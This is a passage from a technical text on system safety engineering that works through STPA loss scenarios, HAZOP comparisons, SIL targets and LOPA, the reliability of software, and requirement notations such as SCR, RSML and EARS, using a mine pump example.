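Leveson and Thomas state that the list of four kinds of unsafe action is provably complete. That completeness doesn't extend to the circumstances, which the analyst still has to think of. An analyst studying the batch reactor could have considered all four kinds for "increase cooling water" and still not thought of a gearbox alarm arriving just after the catalyst was added.

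### Loss scenarios

The last step is to explain how each unsafe action could happen. In U-4, the pump keeps running as methane rises, and this could have several causes. The controller's hardware might fail, or its rule might be wrong, perhaps because the threshold was set for a faster sensor. The supervisor might keep the pump on to fight a flood. Or the software's model of the process might be wrong, for example because the sensor hangs in fresh air from a ventilation duct while gas collects around the motor. The analyst has to continue until they find a cause that somebody can act on. In the last case, that means tracing the wrong reading back to the position of the sensor, which the specification can fix.

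People also act on models of the process. Leveson and Thomas describe a Tupolev that landed in a crosswind in Moscow in 2012. It touched down so softly that its weight-on-wheels switches did not activate, and the thrust reversers stayed locked. The pilots expected the reversers to deploy as usual and applied high engine power to stop faster. This pushed the aircraft forward, and it hit a highway embankment. The locking logic resembles that of the Warsaw A320, but here the loss also depended on what the pilots believed the automation had done.

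Hazards can also arise when the controller gives the right command. The software may set its output to off but the contactor stays closed, or the motor may turn while a blocked pipe keeps the water in the mine. Software often assumes that its previous command worked, which Leveson and Thomas single out as a common flaw when there is no feedback to show otherwise. A flow meter on the pump's outlet would supply that feedback.

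One cause may also disable both the equipment and its protection. In 2013 an aircraft battery malfunctioned and gave off smoke, and the same malfunction cut the power to the valves that should have kept the smoke out of the cabin. In the mine, rising water could similarly reach the pump's electrical supply. Leveson and Thomas want complete scenarios because a list of separate items such as "loss of power" and "high water" would not show that one can cause the other.

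### Explosion against flooding

The constraints in the table conflict. When the water is at the high mark and methane is at 1.5%, C-1 requires the software to start the pump and C-2 forbids it. If the gas arrives while the pump is running, C-4 requires the software to stop the pump and C-5 forbids it.

Suppose the mine has 120 cubic metres of reserve space when a methane stop begins, and 2 cubic metres of water flow in each minute. The reserve fills in 120 ÷ 2 = 60 minutes. The specification must define whether people start leaving at 60 minutes or are out by then. SC-3 requires them to be out, so the order to leave must come at 60 minutes minus the time the evacuation takes.

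The 60 minutes also apply only to a full reserve. A 40-minute stop uses 80 cubic metres. If a second leak follows before the pump has recovered any of that space, only 20 minutes remain, so restarting the clock at 60 would be dangerous.

Safety constraints often conflict. In *Engineering a Safer World*, Leveson gives the example of automatic train doors, which must stay shut unless the train is stopped at a platform but must open anywhere in an emergency. If the specification does not resolve such a conflict, the programmer may settle it by the order of two lines of code without knowing there was a choice.

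For the pump, there is a good case for putting the explosion first. An explosion gives no time to escape, while a flood gives people up to an hour to leave. The priority can be written into the constraints:

- While methane is at 1.5% or more, the pump stays off at any water level.
- C-1, C-3 and C-5 apply only when methane is below the band in which sensor error and lag may keep the pump off.
- When a methane stop begins, the supervisor receives an alarm and sees how much time the remaining reserve allows.
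- If the gas has not cleared in time, the supervisor evacuates the mine.

This order assumes that people can leave the mine. Methane explodes in air only at concentrations of about 5% and above, so the 1.5% limit leaves a wide margin, and a supervisor with miners trapped below might reasonably want to pump at 1.6%. The specification should state whether anyone may override the stop, and up to what concentration. Once everyone is out, the choice is between water damage and fire damage, and the owner may also have a preference.

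### Thomas's formal version

A conflict between two constraints is easy to see in a table of seven rows. *Extending and Automating a Systems-Theoretic Hazard Analysis for Requirements Generation and Analysis* (Thomas, 2013), a doctoral thesis supervised by Leveson, gives STPA a mathematical structure that lets software find conflicts in much larger tables.

A hazardous control action has four elements: the controller, the command, whether the controller gives it, and the context. The context is a combination of values of named variables, so the analyst can list every combination and ask two questions about each one. Does giving the command lead to a hazard? Does withholding it? For "start pump", with three ranges of water level and two of methane, the list has six rows:

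| Water | Methane | Hazard if the pump starts | Hazard if it does not | Requirement |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| At or above high mark | Below 1.5% | None | H-2 | Start |
| At or above high mark | 1.5% or more | H-1 | H-2 | Conflict |
| Between the marks | Below 1.5% | None | None | Either |
| Between the marks | 1.5% or more | H-1 | None | Do not start |
| At or below low mark | Below 1.5% | H-3 | None | Do not start |
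| At or below low mark | 1.5% or more | H-1 and H-3 | None | Do not start |

The last column follows mechanically from the two before it. If only withholding the command leads to a hazard, the software must give it. If only giving the command leads to a hazard, the software must withhold it. If both do, no software can avoid both hazards in that context, and people have to decide which is more important to avoid. The fifth row also shows that starting the pump when the sump is nearly empty is unsafe, which the earlier table missed.

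Thomas's method expresses the requirements as formal tables and also checks them against requirements unrelated to safety. If the mine's owner wanted to pump only at night, when electricity is cheap, that would conflict with the first row whenever the water reached the high mark by day. The same check would have exposed the problem with the reactor's freeze rule if the reactor's table had included a variable for "fault detected". When the catalyst is fresh, cooling is low and there is a fault, the safety requirement is to add water, but the freeze rule forbids any change.

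The table has one row for each combination of values, so ten variables with three values each give 59,049 rows. Thomas reduces the work by first analysing the system at a more abstract level, simplifying the logic and using general rules to fill in many rows at once. The thesis applies the method to a train door controller and a nuclear plant's main steam isolation valve. People still have to choose the variables and decide which combinations are hazardous, and the table cannot reveal a conflict that depends on a variable they left out. For example, the pump's table has no variable for the remaining reserve, so it does not distinguish the first minute of a methane stop from the fifty-ninth.

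### Comparisons with older methods

The strongest claims for STPA come from the people who developed it. Leveson and Thomas write that in every evaluation, STPA found all the causal scenarios that the traditional methods found, found many more, and cost much less. They refer readers to presentations at MIT's own STPA workshops for evidence.

Leveson (2026), in *A powerful new approach to loss prevention*, is more cautious about HAZOP. Leveson writes that very few scientific studies have compared it with STPA, and that published ones often use simple systems and compare experienced HAZOP teams with STPA beginners. The two methods' costs also still need to be compared.

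The comparison of HAZOP and STPA that Leveson considers the most scientific took place at a fertiliser plant. John Thomas, the handbook's co-author, appears to have co-written it. Before the plant started up, an experienced HAZOP team analysed its carbon dioxide removal system and produced 436 actions, which independent reviewers checked. The plant later had a hydrogen fire. The HAZOP team had not identified that a seal-gas supply valve needed to close when a reactor called the methanator tripped. An STPA team that did not know about the fire then analysed the same system, using only information from before start-up, and identified the fire's causes and the right corrections. The STPA team had less than half as many people as the HAZOP team and less than half the time.

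Both teams found physical causes such as blocked valves. The HAZOP team did not adequately consider missing or unsafe logic in the automation, conflicting commands from several controllers, or operators' mistaken assumptions about what the automation would do. STPA's control structure leads analysts to look for these kinds of causes.

The choice of plant favored STPA, however. The plant had already had an incident that its HAZOP team missed, so on that incident STPA could only match or beat HAZOP. A fair estimate would also need plants that had an incident even though an STPA team had done the original analysis. The STPA team knew the plant less well, but being able to ask questions as they arose may have helped it. The result is good evidence that STPA can find control problems that a competent HAZOP misses, but one plant is not enough to show how often this happens or whether a team that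 uses STPA can safely skip the HAZOP.

### Too many requirements, and no likelihoods

Chen, El Badaoui and colleagues (2025) report in *A Scalable Framework for the Management of STPA Requirements* that using STPA to analyse a complex system, such as a helicopter operation, can yield up to a few thousand requirements. Discarding some is risky because, according to *A Structured Framework for Prioritizing Unsafe Control Actions in STPA* (2025), every unsafe control action is relevant and stakeholders rank them differently.

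*Systematic Hazard Analysis for Frontier AI using STPA* (2025) and *Exploring Systems-Thinking Approaches to Loss of Control Risk* (2026) both apply STPA to AI. For teams that find the method too heavy, the first suggests concentrating on one priority loss. The team still draws the full control structure, but pursues only the unsafe actions that could lead to that loss. This would save little work for the mine, since both main hazards can kill people. Language models can take over some of the clerical work, and *An LLM-Integrated Framework for Completion, Management, and Tracing of STPA* (2025) proposes one way to do this.

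Chen and colleagues worked with the UK Civil Aviation Authority on electric aircraft that take off vertically. They kept the wide scope but ranked the unsafe actions, then derived requirements only for those in the top two of five priority levels. This gave 432 requirements. After merging duplicates, they had 202, each still linked to the unsafe actions and causes behind it.

They then scored each requirement on four factors:

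- type of remedy (weight 0.4), from a design change that eliminates the cause down to training and procedures
- whether existing regulations already cover it (0.3)
- cost (0.15)
- time needed (0.15)

On the type scale, a pump motor that cannot ignite gas would score highest, followed by an automatic methane cut-off, an alarm and an evacuation drill. To test how stable the ranking was, the scores were varied by 10% either way over many simulated runs. Each requirement's average rank was then combined with how much its rank moved, and the result was multiplied by the priority of the unsafe action that the requirement addresses.

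Merging duplicates is useful, and the links make it safe. The ranking is more debatable because cheap and quick remedies score higher, which is sensible for deciding what to do first but not what matters most. Varying the experts' scores shows which ranks are sensitive to those scores, and some requirements moved more than five places between two simulations. However, it cannot correct a judgement that all the experts got wrong. Chen and colleagues acknowledge that they have validated the method on only one case.

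They call the regulation factor in their formula "likelihood", but it is a yes-or-no score that assumes a cause is likely if no regulation covers it. This is close to the main objection to STPA, that it does not estimate probabilities. Leveson and Thomas defend the omission by arguing that software and people do not fail at random, so a failure rate for them has little meaning. They also point out that estimates can be badly wrong. The manufacturer of the batteries in the 2013 smoke incident had calculated that a cell would vent once in 10 million flight hours, but two batteries malfunctioned within two weeks.

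When money is limited, though, even a bad estimate is worth having. The team can use STPA to establish that a long methane leak will force the mine to evacuate, and that a bigger sump would allow more time. The decision to dig one depends on how often leaks last longer than an hour, which the team would have to get from the mine's gas records.

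## Setting how reliable each safety function must be

The mine's gas records also help determine how reliable the methane stop has to be. Constraint C-6 requires the motor to be off before methane reaches 1.5%, but sensors, computers and contactors sometimes fail. If the specification does not limit how often the stop may fail, the designers have to guess how much protection to build.

A safety requirement therefore has two parts, which the textbook *Safety Instrumented Systems* calls functional and integrity requirements. The functional requirement describes one protective action, or safety function, with its trigger, time limit and safe state. *Functional safety* (2008), a Bureau of Indian Standards reprint of international guidance, gives the example of closing a certain valve within 5 seconds when the pressure in a vessel reaches 100 bar. The pump's safety function is to set the motor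 output to off within 2 seconds of the methane reading reaching 1.1%. The integrity requirement states how reliably the safety function must work.

### Demand and safety integrity levels

A demand is an occasion when the function has to act. *Functional Safety*, a Norwegian course text (Lundteigen, 2026), defines low demand as less than one demand a year on average, and high demand as one or more. A function that works all the time as part of normal operation is in continuous mode. Starting the pump at the high-water mark is a high-demand function, while the methane stop is a low-demand one because it has one demand every two years.

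In low demand mode, engineers use the average probability of failure on demand (PFD), the chance that the function fails when needed. The main concern is a fault that has stayed hidden since the last test. If a component develops such faults at a steady rate λ and a test every *T* years finds them, its PFD is about λ*T*/2. For example, at 0.004 faults a year, yearly tests give a PFD of 0.002, and tests every two years give 0.004. In high demand and continuous modes, a fault soon causes trouble, so engineers use the frequency of dangerous failures per hour.

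The process industries' standard for safety functions is IEC 61511, from the International Electrotechnical Commission (IEC). Its first part, *Functional safety* (2016), divides both scales into four safety integrity levels (SILs):

| Level | PFD (low demand) | Risk reduction | Dangerous failures per hour (high demand or continuous) |
|---|---|---|---|
| SIL 1 | 0.01 to 0.1 | 10 to 100 times | 10⁻⁶ to 10⁻⁵ |
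| SIL 2 | 0.001 to 0.01 | 100 to 1,000 times | 10⁻⁷ to 10⁻⁶ |
| SIL 3 | 0.0001 to 0.001 | 1,000 to 10,000 times | 10⁻⁸ to 10⁻⁷ |
| SIL 4 | 0.00001 to 0.0001 | 10,000 to 100,000 times | 10⁻⁹ to 10⁻⁸ |

Railway signalling often uses SIL 4, but some industries consider it unrealistic. If a plant seems to need its risk reduced by a factor of more than 10,000, IEC requires the plant's designers to look first for ways to change the process or add other kinds of protection.

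A level applies to a whole function, from sensor to actuator. *A Discussion of Some Common Pitfalls* (Chambers and Pearson, 2011) gives the example of a control loop whose sensor, computer and valve have dangerous failure rates of 3.5, 1.5 and 5 per million hours. Each rate is below 10 per million hours, but the total for the loop is exactly 10.

### Working out the target

A team can use layer-of-protection analysis (LOPA) to calculate the probability of failure on demand (PFD) that a safety function needs. The team estimates how often the dangerous situation arises, then multiplies that frequency by the probability that each other safeguard fails and by the probability of any further condition the accident needs, such as a spark. It compares the resulting accident rate with a tolerable rate to find how much risk the new function must remove.

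For the methane stop, with illustrative figures:

- Methane passes the limit with the pump running 0.5 times a year.
- The other protection fails 1 time in 10.
- The gas ignites 1 time in 10.
- The tolerable rate is 0.00001 explosions a year.

Without the methane stop, the mine would have 0.5 × 0.1 × 0.1 = 0.005 explosions a year, or one every 200 years. The stop's probability of failure per demand must therefore be at most 0.00001 ÷ 0.005 = 0.002. This requires a 500-fold reduction in risk, which falls in SIL 2.

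The specification should give the required PFD of 0.002 as well as the level, SIL 2. A stop with a PFD of 0.009 would also meet SIL 2, but it would allow 0.000045 explosions a year, four and a half times the tolerable rate.

Setting the tolerable rate means deciding how much risk of death to accept, which can't be determined by measurement. The McGill exercise allowed a one in ten million chance of explosion over the system's lifetime. If the mine runs for 20 years, that is 5 × 10⁻⁹ explosions a year, and the methane stop would need a PFD of one in a million, which is more demanding than SIL 4.

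### When an estimate is wrong

The target of 0.002 is close to the boundary with SIL 3. If the true risk is more than twice the estimate, the mine needs SIL 3, and if it is less than a fifth of the estimate, SIL 1 is enough. An error of ten in any one factor therefore changes the level:

| Illustrative change | Explosions a year without the stop | PFD allowed | Level |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0.005 | 0.002 | SIL 2 |
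| Gas always ignites | 0.05 | 0.0002 | SIL 3 |
| Gas ignites 1 time in 100 | 0.0005 | 0.02 | SIL 1 |
| Other protection always fails | 0.05 | 0.0002 | SIL 3 |
| Other protection fails 1 time in 100 | 0.0005 | 0.02 | SIL 1 |
| Other protection fails 1 time in 1,000 | 0.00005 | 0.2 | None |

The number of demands is a special case because it also determines which SIL scale applies. At 5 demands a year, the same calculation would give SIL 3, but the stop would then be a high-demand function, so the hourly scale would apply. If each dangerous failure causes at most one missed stop before somebody repairs it, the mine can tolerate 0.00001 ÷ (0.1 × 0.1) = 0.001 dangerous failures a year, or about 1.1 × 10⁻⁷ an hour, which is just inside SIL 2. The Indian reprint advises plants to review the demand rate in operation and adjust the level if the original estimate was too low.

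Suppose the other protection is the supervisor, who hears a gas alarm and cuts the power. HSE gives 0.1 as the typical probability that an operator in a well-designed system fails to act correctly on demand, and 0.01 as the best that exceptional care might achieve. Chambers and Pearson found studies that used 0.001. In the mine, that figure would remove the need for a SIL-rated stop. One engineer told them that the company had always used its error probabilities and that he did not know where they came from.

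*A review of Layers of Protection Analysis (LOPA) analyses of overfill* (Chambers, Wilday and Turner, 2009) examined 15 LOPA studies carried out after the December 2005 explosion at the Buncefield fuel depot in England, where a petrol tank overflowed and the vapour ignited. The studies came from similar sites, but the probability of ignition they assumed ranged from 0.03 to 0.9. The same range in the mine would move the allowed PFD from about 0.007 to 0.0002, or from SIL 2 to SIL 3. Some of the variation may reflect real differences between sites, but many of the studies took their ignition figures from data on blowouts at offshore platforms. Only one of the 15 included a sensitivity analysis, and it varied a single input.

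Eleven of the 15 sites had SIL 2 as their target. Yet by Chambers and colleagues' figures, the risk reduction those sites still needed ranged from about 2-fold, which needs no SIL, to about 1,900-fold, which needs SIL 3, so the target was evidently not chosen by calculation alone. Chambers and colleagues still considered it reasonable to recommend high-integrity protection because the data were so poor.

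### Layers that fail together

Multiplying the probabilities is only valid if the layers fail independently. Suppose that the supervisor's alarm and the methane stop use the same sensor, and that this sensor accounts for half of the stop's PFD of 0.002. With a probability of 0.001, the sensor fails and disables both layers. With another 0.001, the stop fails for a different reason, and the supervisor then misses the alarm 1 time in 10. The probability that both layers fail is

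0.001 + 0.001 × 0.1 = 0.0011

If the two failed independently, the probability of both failing would be 0.1 × 0.002 = 0.0002. With the shared sensor, the mine would have 0.5 × 0.1 × 0.0011 = 0.000055 explosions a year, 5.5 times the tolerable rate. A better computer or contactor could not solve this, because failures of the shared sensor alone would cause 0.00005 explosions a year. The alarm needs its own sensor, preferably of a different type, since two identical sensors can fail for the same reason.

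Many of the Buncefield-type studies did not show that their protection layers were independent. Often two layers appeared to share a level gauge or a controller. Some studies counted low staffing twice, once because fewer people would be near an explosion and again because fewer would die.

The mine's software can create the same problem if one computer both controls the water level and stops the pump when methane is too high. IEC allows designers to claim at most a tenfold risk reduction for an ordinary control system that does not meet the standard. If the methane stop shares that computer, all hardware and software that could interfere with the stop must meet the reliability level required for the stop. It may be cheaper to put the methane stop on a small separate controller.

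### What the specification must contain

IEC 61511 requires a safety requirements specification with 29 items, as far as they apply. They are grouped here by subject, with illustrative entries for the pump:

| Subject | Required contents | Example for the methane stop |
|---|---|---|
| Function | Description of each function; its input and output devices; measurements, range, accuracy and trip points; logic from inputs to outputs; output actions and what counts as success; response time | Output off within 2 seconds of a 1.1% reading, and motor off 1 second later |
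| Safe state | Safe state for each function; safe states that are hazardous together; dangerous combinations of outputs | Motor off, with a limit on how long before the mine floods |
| Integrity | SIL and demand mode; sources and rate of demands; common causes of failure; highest acceptable rate of false trips | PFD of 0.002, SIL 2, low demand, 0.5 demands a year |
| Testing and repair | Test intervals; how to carry out the tests; achievable repair time | Test gas applied to the sensor once a year |
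| Stopping and restarting | Manual shutdown; whether to trip by applying or removing power; resetting; start-up and restart procedures | Loss of power opens the contactor |
| Faults and bypasses | Failure modes and the response to each; action when the safety system detects its own fault; control and removal of bypasses | Who may bypass the sensor, and for how long |
| Operating modes | The plant's modes and what each function must do in them; normal and abnormal modes and procedures, including any that need extra functions | Pumping, sensor calibration, evacuation |
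| Surroundings | Interfaces with other systems and operators; extremes of environment; functions that must survive an accident | Dust, damp and rising water |
| Program | Safety requirements for the application program | Checks for frozen or out-of-range readings |

The limit on false trips matters more for the pump than for many machines, because the mine can flood if the pump stops. The PFD covers only failures to stop the motor, so a design that stopped it at the slightest sign of a problem could still meet the target of 0.002.

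Teams can easily overlook dangerous combinations of outputs. In a mine, for example, one safety function might stop the pump while another cuts power to a ventilation fan, so the gas would linger as the water rose. Ed Marszal, president of the consultancy Kenexis, says in a company podcast that he has seen only a handful of such cases, but he recommends a checklist question about them because hazard analyses usually consider one deviation at a time. He also advises against filling in every item separately for every function. Temperature and humidity limits, for example, can go in one general requirement, and repair times can stay in the reliability calculations so that nobody has to keep two copies consistent.

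### Failure probabilities for software

Hardware fails at unpredictable times, but engineers can estimate its failure rate from large numbers of similar parts. Software faults are systematic: they come from mistakes in the specification, design or code, exist in every copy of the program, and cause the same failure whenever the same conditions recur. Adding a second identical computer therefore protects against a broken chip but not against a wrong threshold in the software.

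Standards therefore prescribe more demanding software development methods at higher levels. Lundteigen reproduces tables from IEC 61508, the general standard behind IEC 61511. One table makes project management rules mandatory at every level, with low effectiveness required at SIL 1 and 2, medium at SIL 3 and high at SIL 4. Mathematical specification methods have no recommendation at SIL 1 and are one of several recommended options from SIL 2. Another table favours programming languages with built-in checks and discourages features that are hard to verify, such as pointers.

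Following the methods for SIL 2 is a sensible way to reduce mistakes, but it does not show that the software fails less than once in 100 demands. The IEC acknowledges that many systematic causes of failure can only be assessed qualitatively.

Critics such as Leveson and Thomas think a failure probability means little for software. The Ariane code, for example, was safe in one rocket but led to disaster in the next. In *Software Reliability and the Misuse of Statistics*, Daniels and Tudor (2022) object to predicting software failures with techniques designed for random hardware failures. They point out that IEC 61508 accepts these techniques, while DO-178C, the standard for airborne software, rejects them. In a mailing-list message, *What do we know about software reliability?* (2020), Tudor acknowledges that the UK nuclear industry uses statistical testing but argues that the figures apply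 to whole systems. He thinks engineers would do better to give reasons for trusting the software.

The usual defence is that the demands on a program are unpredictable even if the program itself is predictable. Suppose the methane stop fails only if the gas reaches the threshold at the same instant as the water reaches the low mark. The failure is certain under those conditions, but nobody knows which leak will produce them, so a probability per demand makes sense. That probability applies to the software in a particular mine and could be different in another. This also accounts for the Ariane example, since the new rocket changed the demands.

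The simplest model is a Bernoulli process, in which every demand has the same probability of failure and the outcomes are independent. Ladkin (2022), in *Evaluating Software Execution as a Bernoulli Process*, replies that Daniels and Tudor's counterexamples do not meet these conditions and so do not show that the model is flawed. Littlewood and Strigini, in *A Critical Response to a Recent Paper by Daniels and Tudor*, also defend probabilistic models.

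If the conditions hold, a program with failure probability *p* passes *n* demands in a row with probability (1 − *p*)ⁿ. To be 95% confident that *p* is below 0.002, the testers need (1 − 0.002)ⁿ to be at most 0.05, which takes 1,497 demands without a failure. The mine would take about 3,000 years to produce that many demands, but a simulator that needs 10 minutes for each could finish in about 10 days. But the 0.002 also has to cover failures of the sensor and contactor. If the software's share is a tenth, the testers need about 15,000 demands without a failure, which would take 104 days on the simulator. After a failure, they have to correct the program and start again, because the corrected program is a different one.

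Such testing is infeasible at the strictest levels. Showing with the same confidence that a continuously operating system has fewer than 10⁻⁹ dangerous failures an hour would take about 3 billion failure-free hours, or 340,000 years. Butler and Finelli (1993), in *The infeasibility of quantifying the reliability of life-critical real-time software*, concluded that statistical methods cannot quantify the reliability of life-critical software, even when it is designed to tolerate faults. Their argument is convincing for targets this strict, but it does not rule out testing the methane stop to 0.002.

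The harder problem at SIL 2 is meeting the model's conditions. Ladkin accepts in a mailing-list message, *Safety-Critical Systems eJournal* (2022), that many statistical techniques have prerequisites that are difficult to assure in practice. The simulated leaks have to resemble real ones and occur in the right proportions. If the testers restart the computer before each leak, they will miss a fault that appears only after weeks of running. If the simulated methane never rises faster than 0.02 percentage points a second, the software can pass all 15,000 tests and still stop the motor too late in a mine where methane rises at 0.03.

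## Writing the behaviour as tables, state machines and structured sentences

A reliability target only makes sense if everyone agrees on what a correct response is. The pump's rule, in plain words, is to stop when the methane reading reaches 1.1% and otherwise to pump between the marks. But suppose a methane leak stops the pump when the water is halfway down, and then the gas clears. One programmer might restart the pump to finish the job and another might wait until the water is back at the high mark, and both would have followed the rule.

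Several notations make such gaps easier to see. The examples below all express the first choice, in which the pump resumes and runs until the water reaches the low mark. They keep the illustrative threshold of 1.1%.

### Describing only external behaviour

In the 1970s, US Navy researchers set out to rewrite the flight software of the A-7 aircraft. The new program had to do exactly what the old one did, but nobody had an accurate description of the old one. Heninger (1980) recalls in *Specifying Software Requirements for Complex Systems* that different people answered the same question differently, and that the team could settle some questions only by experimenting with the existing system. Their requirements document condensed several shelves of paper into 500 pages.

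The A-7 document treats the program as a black box, specifying the outputs and when they are required, but not how to calculate them. One reason is that pilots know what the aircraft should do and programmers know how to write software, so neither group can properly judge a document that mixes the two. Another is that describing one possible program rules out better ones. The document had to be true of both the old program and the new one, which were quite different. It does include hardware facts that programmers cannot change, such as the instruction that reads a particular switch.

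Heninger's team first tried to write each output as a mathematical function of the inputs. This failed because most outputs depended on chains of intermediate values, and tracing these back to the inputs would have meant describing a program. They instead described outputs using conditions that a pilot would recognise. For example, one output changes when the aircraft crosses 70° of latitude, and the programmers decide how to detect this.

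Leveson and colleagues add that experts find errors more easily when the document resembles the way they already think about the process. They acknowledge that a black-box specification is further from the code, so programmers may need a separate design document to get from one to the other.

### The A-7 tables

The Navy's method became known as Software Cost Reduction (SCR). The A-7 computer had 70 inputs and 95 outputs, and the method makes exactly one function responsible for each output. Tables define the functions, using three ideas:

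- A condition is true or false over a stretch of time, such as Methane < 1.1.
- An event is the instant when a condition changes. @T(Water ≥ High) is the instant when the water reading reaches the high mark. @F marks a condition becoming false.
- A mode is a named group of system states in which the same rules of behaviour apply.

The pump needs two modes. It is Draining from the time the water reaches the high mark until the water has fallen to the low mark, and Waiting the rest of the time. An event table gives the changes:

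| Current mode | Event | New mode |
|---|---|---|
| Waiting | @T(Water ≥ High) | Draining |
| Draining | @T(Water ≤ Low) | Waiting |

A condition table then sets the motor output:

| Mode | Output on | Output off |
|---|---|---|
| Draining | Methane < 1.1 | Methane ≥ 1.1 |
| Waiting | Never | Always |

To find the output, the reader goes to the row for the current mode, finds the condition that is true, and reads the heading of that column. Gas does not change the mode, so the system stays in Draining when a leak interrupts pumping, and the pump resumes when the gas clears.

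The conditions in each row must not overlap, and together they must cover every case. This makes some mistakes easy to find. If the last cell for Draining contained Methane > 1.1, a reading of exactly 1.1 would have no output.

A specifier might prefer to skip the modes and start the pump with a single event:

@T(Water ≥ High) WHEN Methane < 1.1

*Applying the SCR Requirements Method to the Light Control Case Study* (Heitmeyer and Bharadwaj, 2000) defines @T(c) WHEN d as ¬c ∧ c′ ∧ d, meaning that c was false and d was true before the change, and c is true after it. If the water passes the high mark during a leak, the event does not occur, because methane is not below 1.1%. When the gas clears, the water is already above the mark and cannot pass it again without first falling, so the pump stays off and the mine floods.

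The same line also fails, more rarely, when both readings cross their thresholds in the same step. The pump then starts in high methane because methane was still below 1.1% before the change.

Relying on events can also cause errors at start-up. If the sump is already full when the computer starts, the computer never detects the water rising to the high mark, so even the two-mode version must choose its initial mode from the water level.

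SCR also lets the writer name a complicated condition once and use the name everywhere. In the A-7 document, one name stands for the condition that the speed reported by a navigation sensor is below 1,440 feet per second and has changed by less than 50 feet per second in the last 0.2 seconds. If the limits change, the writer corrects one entry. This matters in large systems. In 1994, Lockheed used SCR to specify the C-130J transport aircraft's flight program, which has more than 250,000 lines of code.

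### How the TCAS II specification was written

The main description of TCAS II, the collision-warning system for aircraft, was once about 300 pages of pseudocode, text that resembles a program. The standard that contained it had needed six extensive revisions since 1983. The US Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) had difficulty certifying equipment without real requirements, so in 1990 a committee from government and industry began writing a specification in English. Leveson's group at the University of California, Irvine, began writing an experimental formal specification.

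The pseudocode recorded what the system did but not why, so the group could not always tell a requirement from an accident of programming. For more than 15 years, people had kept their changes to the code small, which gradually obscured the original idea. The group first built a simple model, then had to complicate it to match errors and poor decisions in the pseudocode, because the FAA had certified the equipment in use against it.

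They started from Statecharts, a notation for drawing state machines. A state machine is a set of states, with arrows for the changes between them. Statecharts can also place several machines side by side. For example, the pump could have one machine for water, with the states Waiting and Draining, and one for gas, with the states Clear and Stop. The motor is on only when the water machine is in Draining and the gas machine is in Clear.

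With two such machines, the drawing has four states and the system has four combinations. With ten, the drawing has only 20 states, but the system has 1,024 combinations. TCAS II can track 30 other aircraft at once, using a separate copy of the same machine for each. The group drew about 100 states on five pages to represent at least 10⁴⁰ combinations.

Each arrow needs a condition, and the group first wrote the conditions in predicate logic. In this notation, the pump's motor is on when

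Methane < 1.1 ∧ (Water ≥ High ∨ (Water > Low ∧ Draining before))

where ∧ means "and" and ∨ means "or". This formula is short enough to read, but one of the TCAS II conditions combined ten different statements in nested brackets. The reviewers included pilots, airline representatives, equipment makers and FAA staff, and most were not computer scientists. They told the group to come up with something else. The group had trouble with the formulas too, and while developing a replacement they found logical errors in their own first attempt.

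Their second version replaced parts of the formulas with English phrases, but the logic was just as complex. The third version was the AND/OR table:

| The motor output is on if | Case 1 | Case 2 |
|---|---|---|
| Methane reading is below 1.1% | T | T |
| Water is at or above the high mark | T | · |
| Water is above the low mark | · | T |
| The system was already draining | · | T |

T means the statement must be true, F means it must be false, and a dot means it does not matter. A column holds if all its entries match, and the motor is on if either column holds. The last three rows alone also define when the system is draining. Case 1 turns the pump on if the computer starts with a full sump, a situation the SCR event did not cover.

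The dots made experts consider each "does not matter" explicitly, and in doing so they noticed omissions. After a ten-minute tutorial, reviewers quickly found errors that the group had made in its first version. The committee abandoned its English draft, and the FAA adopted the formal specification as the official one. The formal specification is about 400 pages long, according to *TCAS specification*, a summary from the University of Washington.

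The group also learned that hiding detail can make a document harder to read. They first hid the inner states of each part of the model, so readers found conditions that referred to states they could not see. The final version mostly has two levels, with fold-out diagrams and a page number attached to every name.

### From RSML to SpecTRM

This work produced the Requirements State Machine Language (RSML). In *Designing a Requirements Specification Language* (1998), Leveson writes that the group was "only half-satisfied" with it.

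One problem was internal events, which are signals inside the model that set the order of its calculations. In Statecharts, which also had them, a signal produced by one change could pre-empt another change that the original input should have caused. RSML first makes all the changes caused by the input, as most readers expect, but this allows two changes to trigger each other forever. Zimmerman, Lundqvist and Leveson, in *Investigating the Readability of State-Based Formal Requirements Specification Languages*, report that internal events caused most of the errors found in the TCAS II specification, and that reviewers interpreted them differently.

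In *SpecTRM*, Leveson, Reese and Heimdahl left internal events out of SpecTRM-RL, the successor to RSML. *Requirements Capture and Evaluation in Nimbus* (Thompson, Whalen and Heimdahl, 2000) describes another version of RSML without them, in which each value is calculated after the values it depends on. For the pump, whether the system is draining is worked out before the motor output is set, without the writer having to specify the order.

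SpecTRM also places the black-box model in the middle of five linked levels. The levels above it cover the system's purpose and the physical principles behind the design, and the levels below it cover the design and the code. The links serve the same function as the numbered constraints in the mine's hazard analysis.

### Structured sentences

Engineers at Rolls-Royce kept to English but restricted its form. Mavin, Wilkinson and colleagues, in *EARS (Easy Approach to Requirements Syntax)*, put any preconditions first, then any trigger, then "the system shall" and the response. They distinguish five types of requirement:

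| Type | Keyword | Example for the pump |
|---|---|---|
| Always active | None | The pump controller shall record every methane stop. |
| Event-driven | When | When the water reaches the low mark, the pump controller shall set the motor output to off. |
| State-driven | While | While the methane reading is below 1.1% and the system is draining, the pump controller shall keep the motor output on. |
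| Unwanted behaviour | If, then | If the methane reading reaches 1.1%, then the pump controller shall set the motor output to off and keep it off until the reading is below 1.1%. |
| Optional feature | Where | Where the pump has a flow meter, the pump controller shall display the flow. |

The three middle sentences express the pump's rule if a glossary defines "draining". Unwanted behaviour has its own keyword because, in the Rolls-Royce team's experience, it accounts for many of the omissions in early requirements.

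A well-formed sentence can still be wrong. An engineer might write, "While the methane reading is below 1.1%, when the water reaches the high mark, the pump controller shall set the motor output to on." EARS requires the precondition to be true already when the trigger occurs. If the water passes the mark during a leak, this sentence does not require the controller to turn the pump on when the methane reading falls back below 1.1%. The SCR event has the same fault, but it is harder to spot in fluent English.

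Mavin and colleagues tested the templates by rewriting part of an airworthiness regulation for aircraft engines. They counted eight common types of problem, including ambiguity, wordiness and omission, before and after the rewrite, and five disappeared. However, the team scored its own rewrite, and some of the new sentences are flawed. The original text required the engine to stay within its limits when a fault causes a change of control mode. The new sentence does not mention the fault, so it applies to every change of mode. Another sentence still forbids "unacceptable" oscillations without defining the term. The templates control grammar, and the team recommends them mainly for high-level requirements from customers and regulators.

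### Adding time limits

The pump's software must set the output to off within 2 seconds of the methane reading reaching 1.1%. NASA's requirements editor, FRET, accepts such rules in a restricted English called FRETish and translates them into temporal logic (Darif, El Boussaidi and colleagues, 2025, *Controlled Natural Language for Requirements Specification*). In FRETish, the rule could be "when methane >= 1.1 the controller shall within 2 seconds satisfy motor_off".

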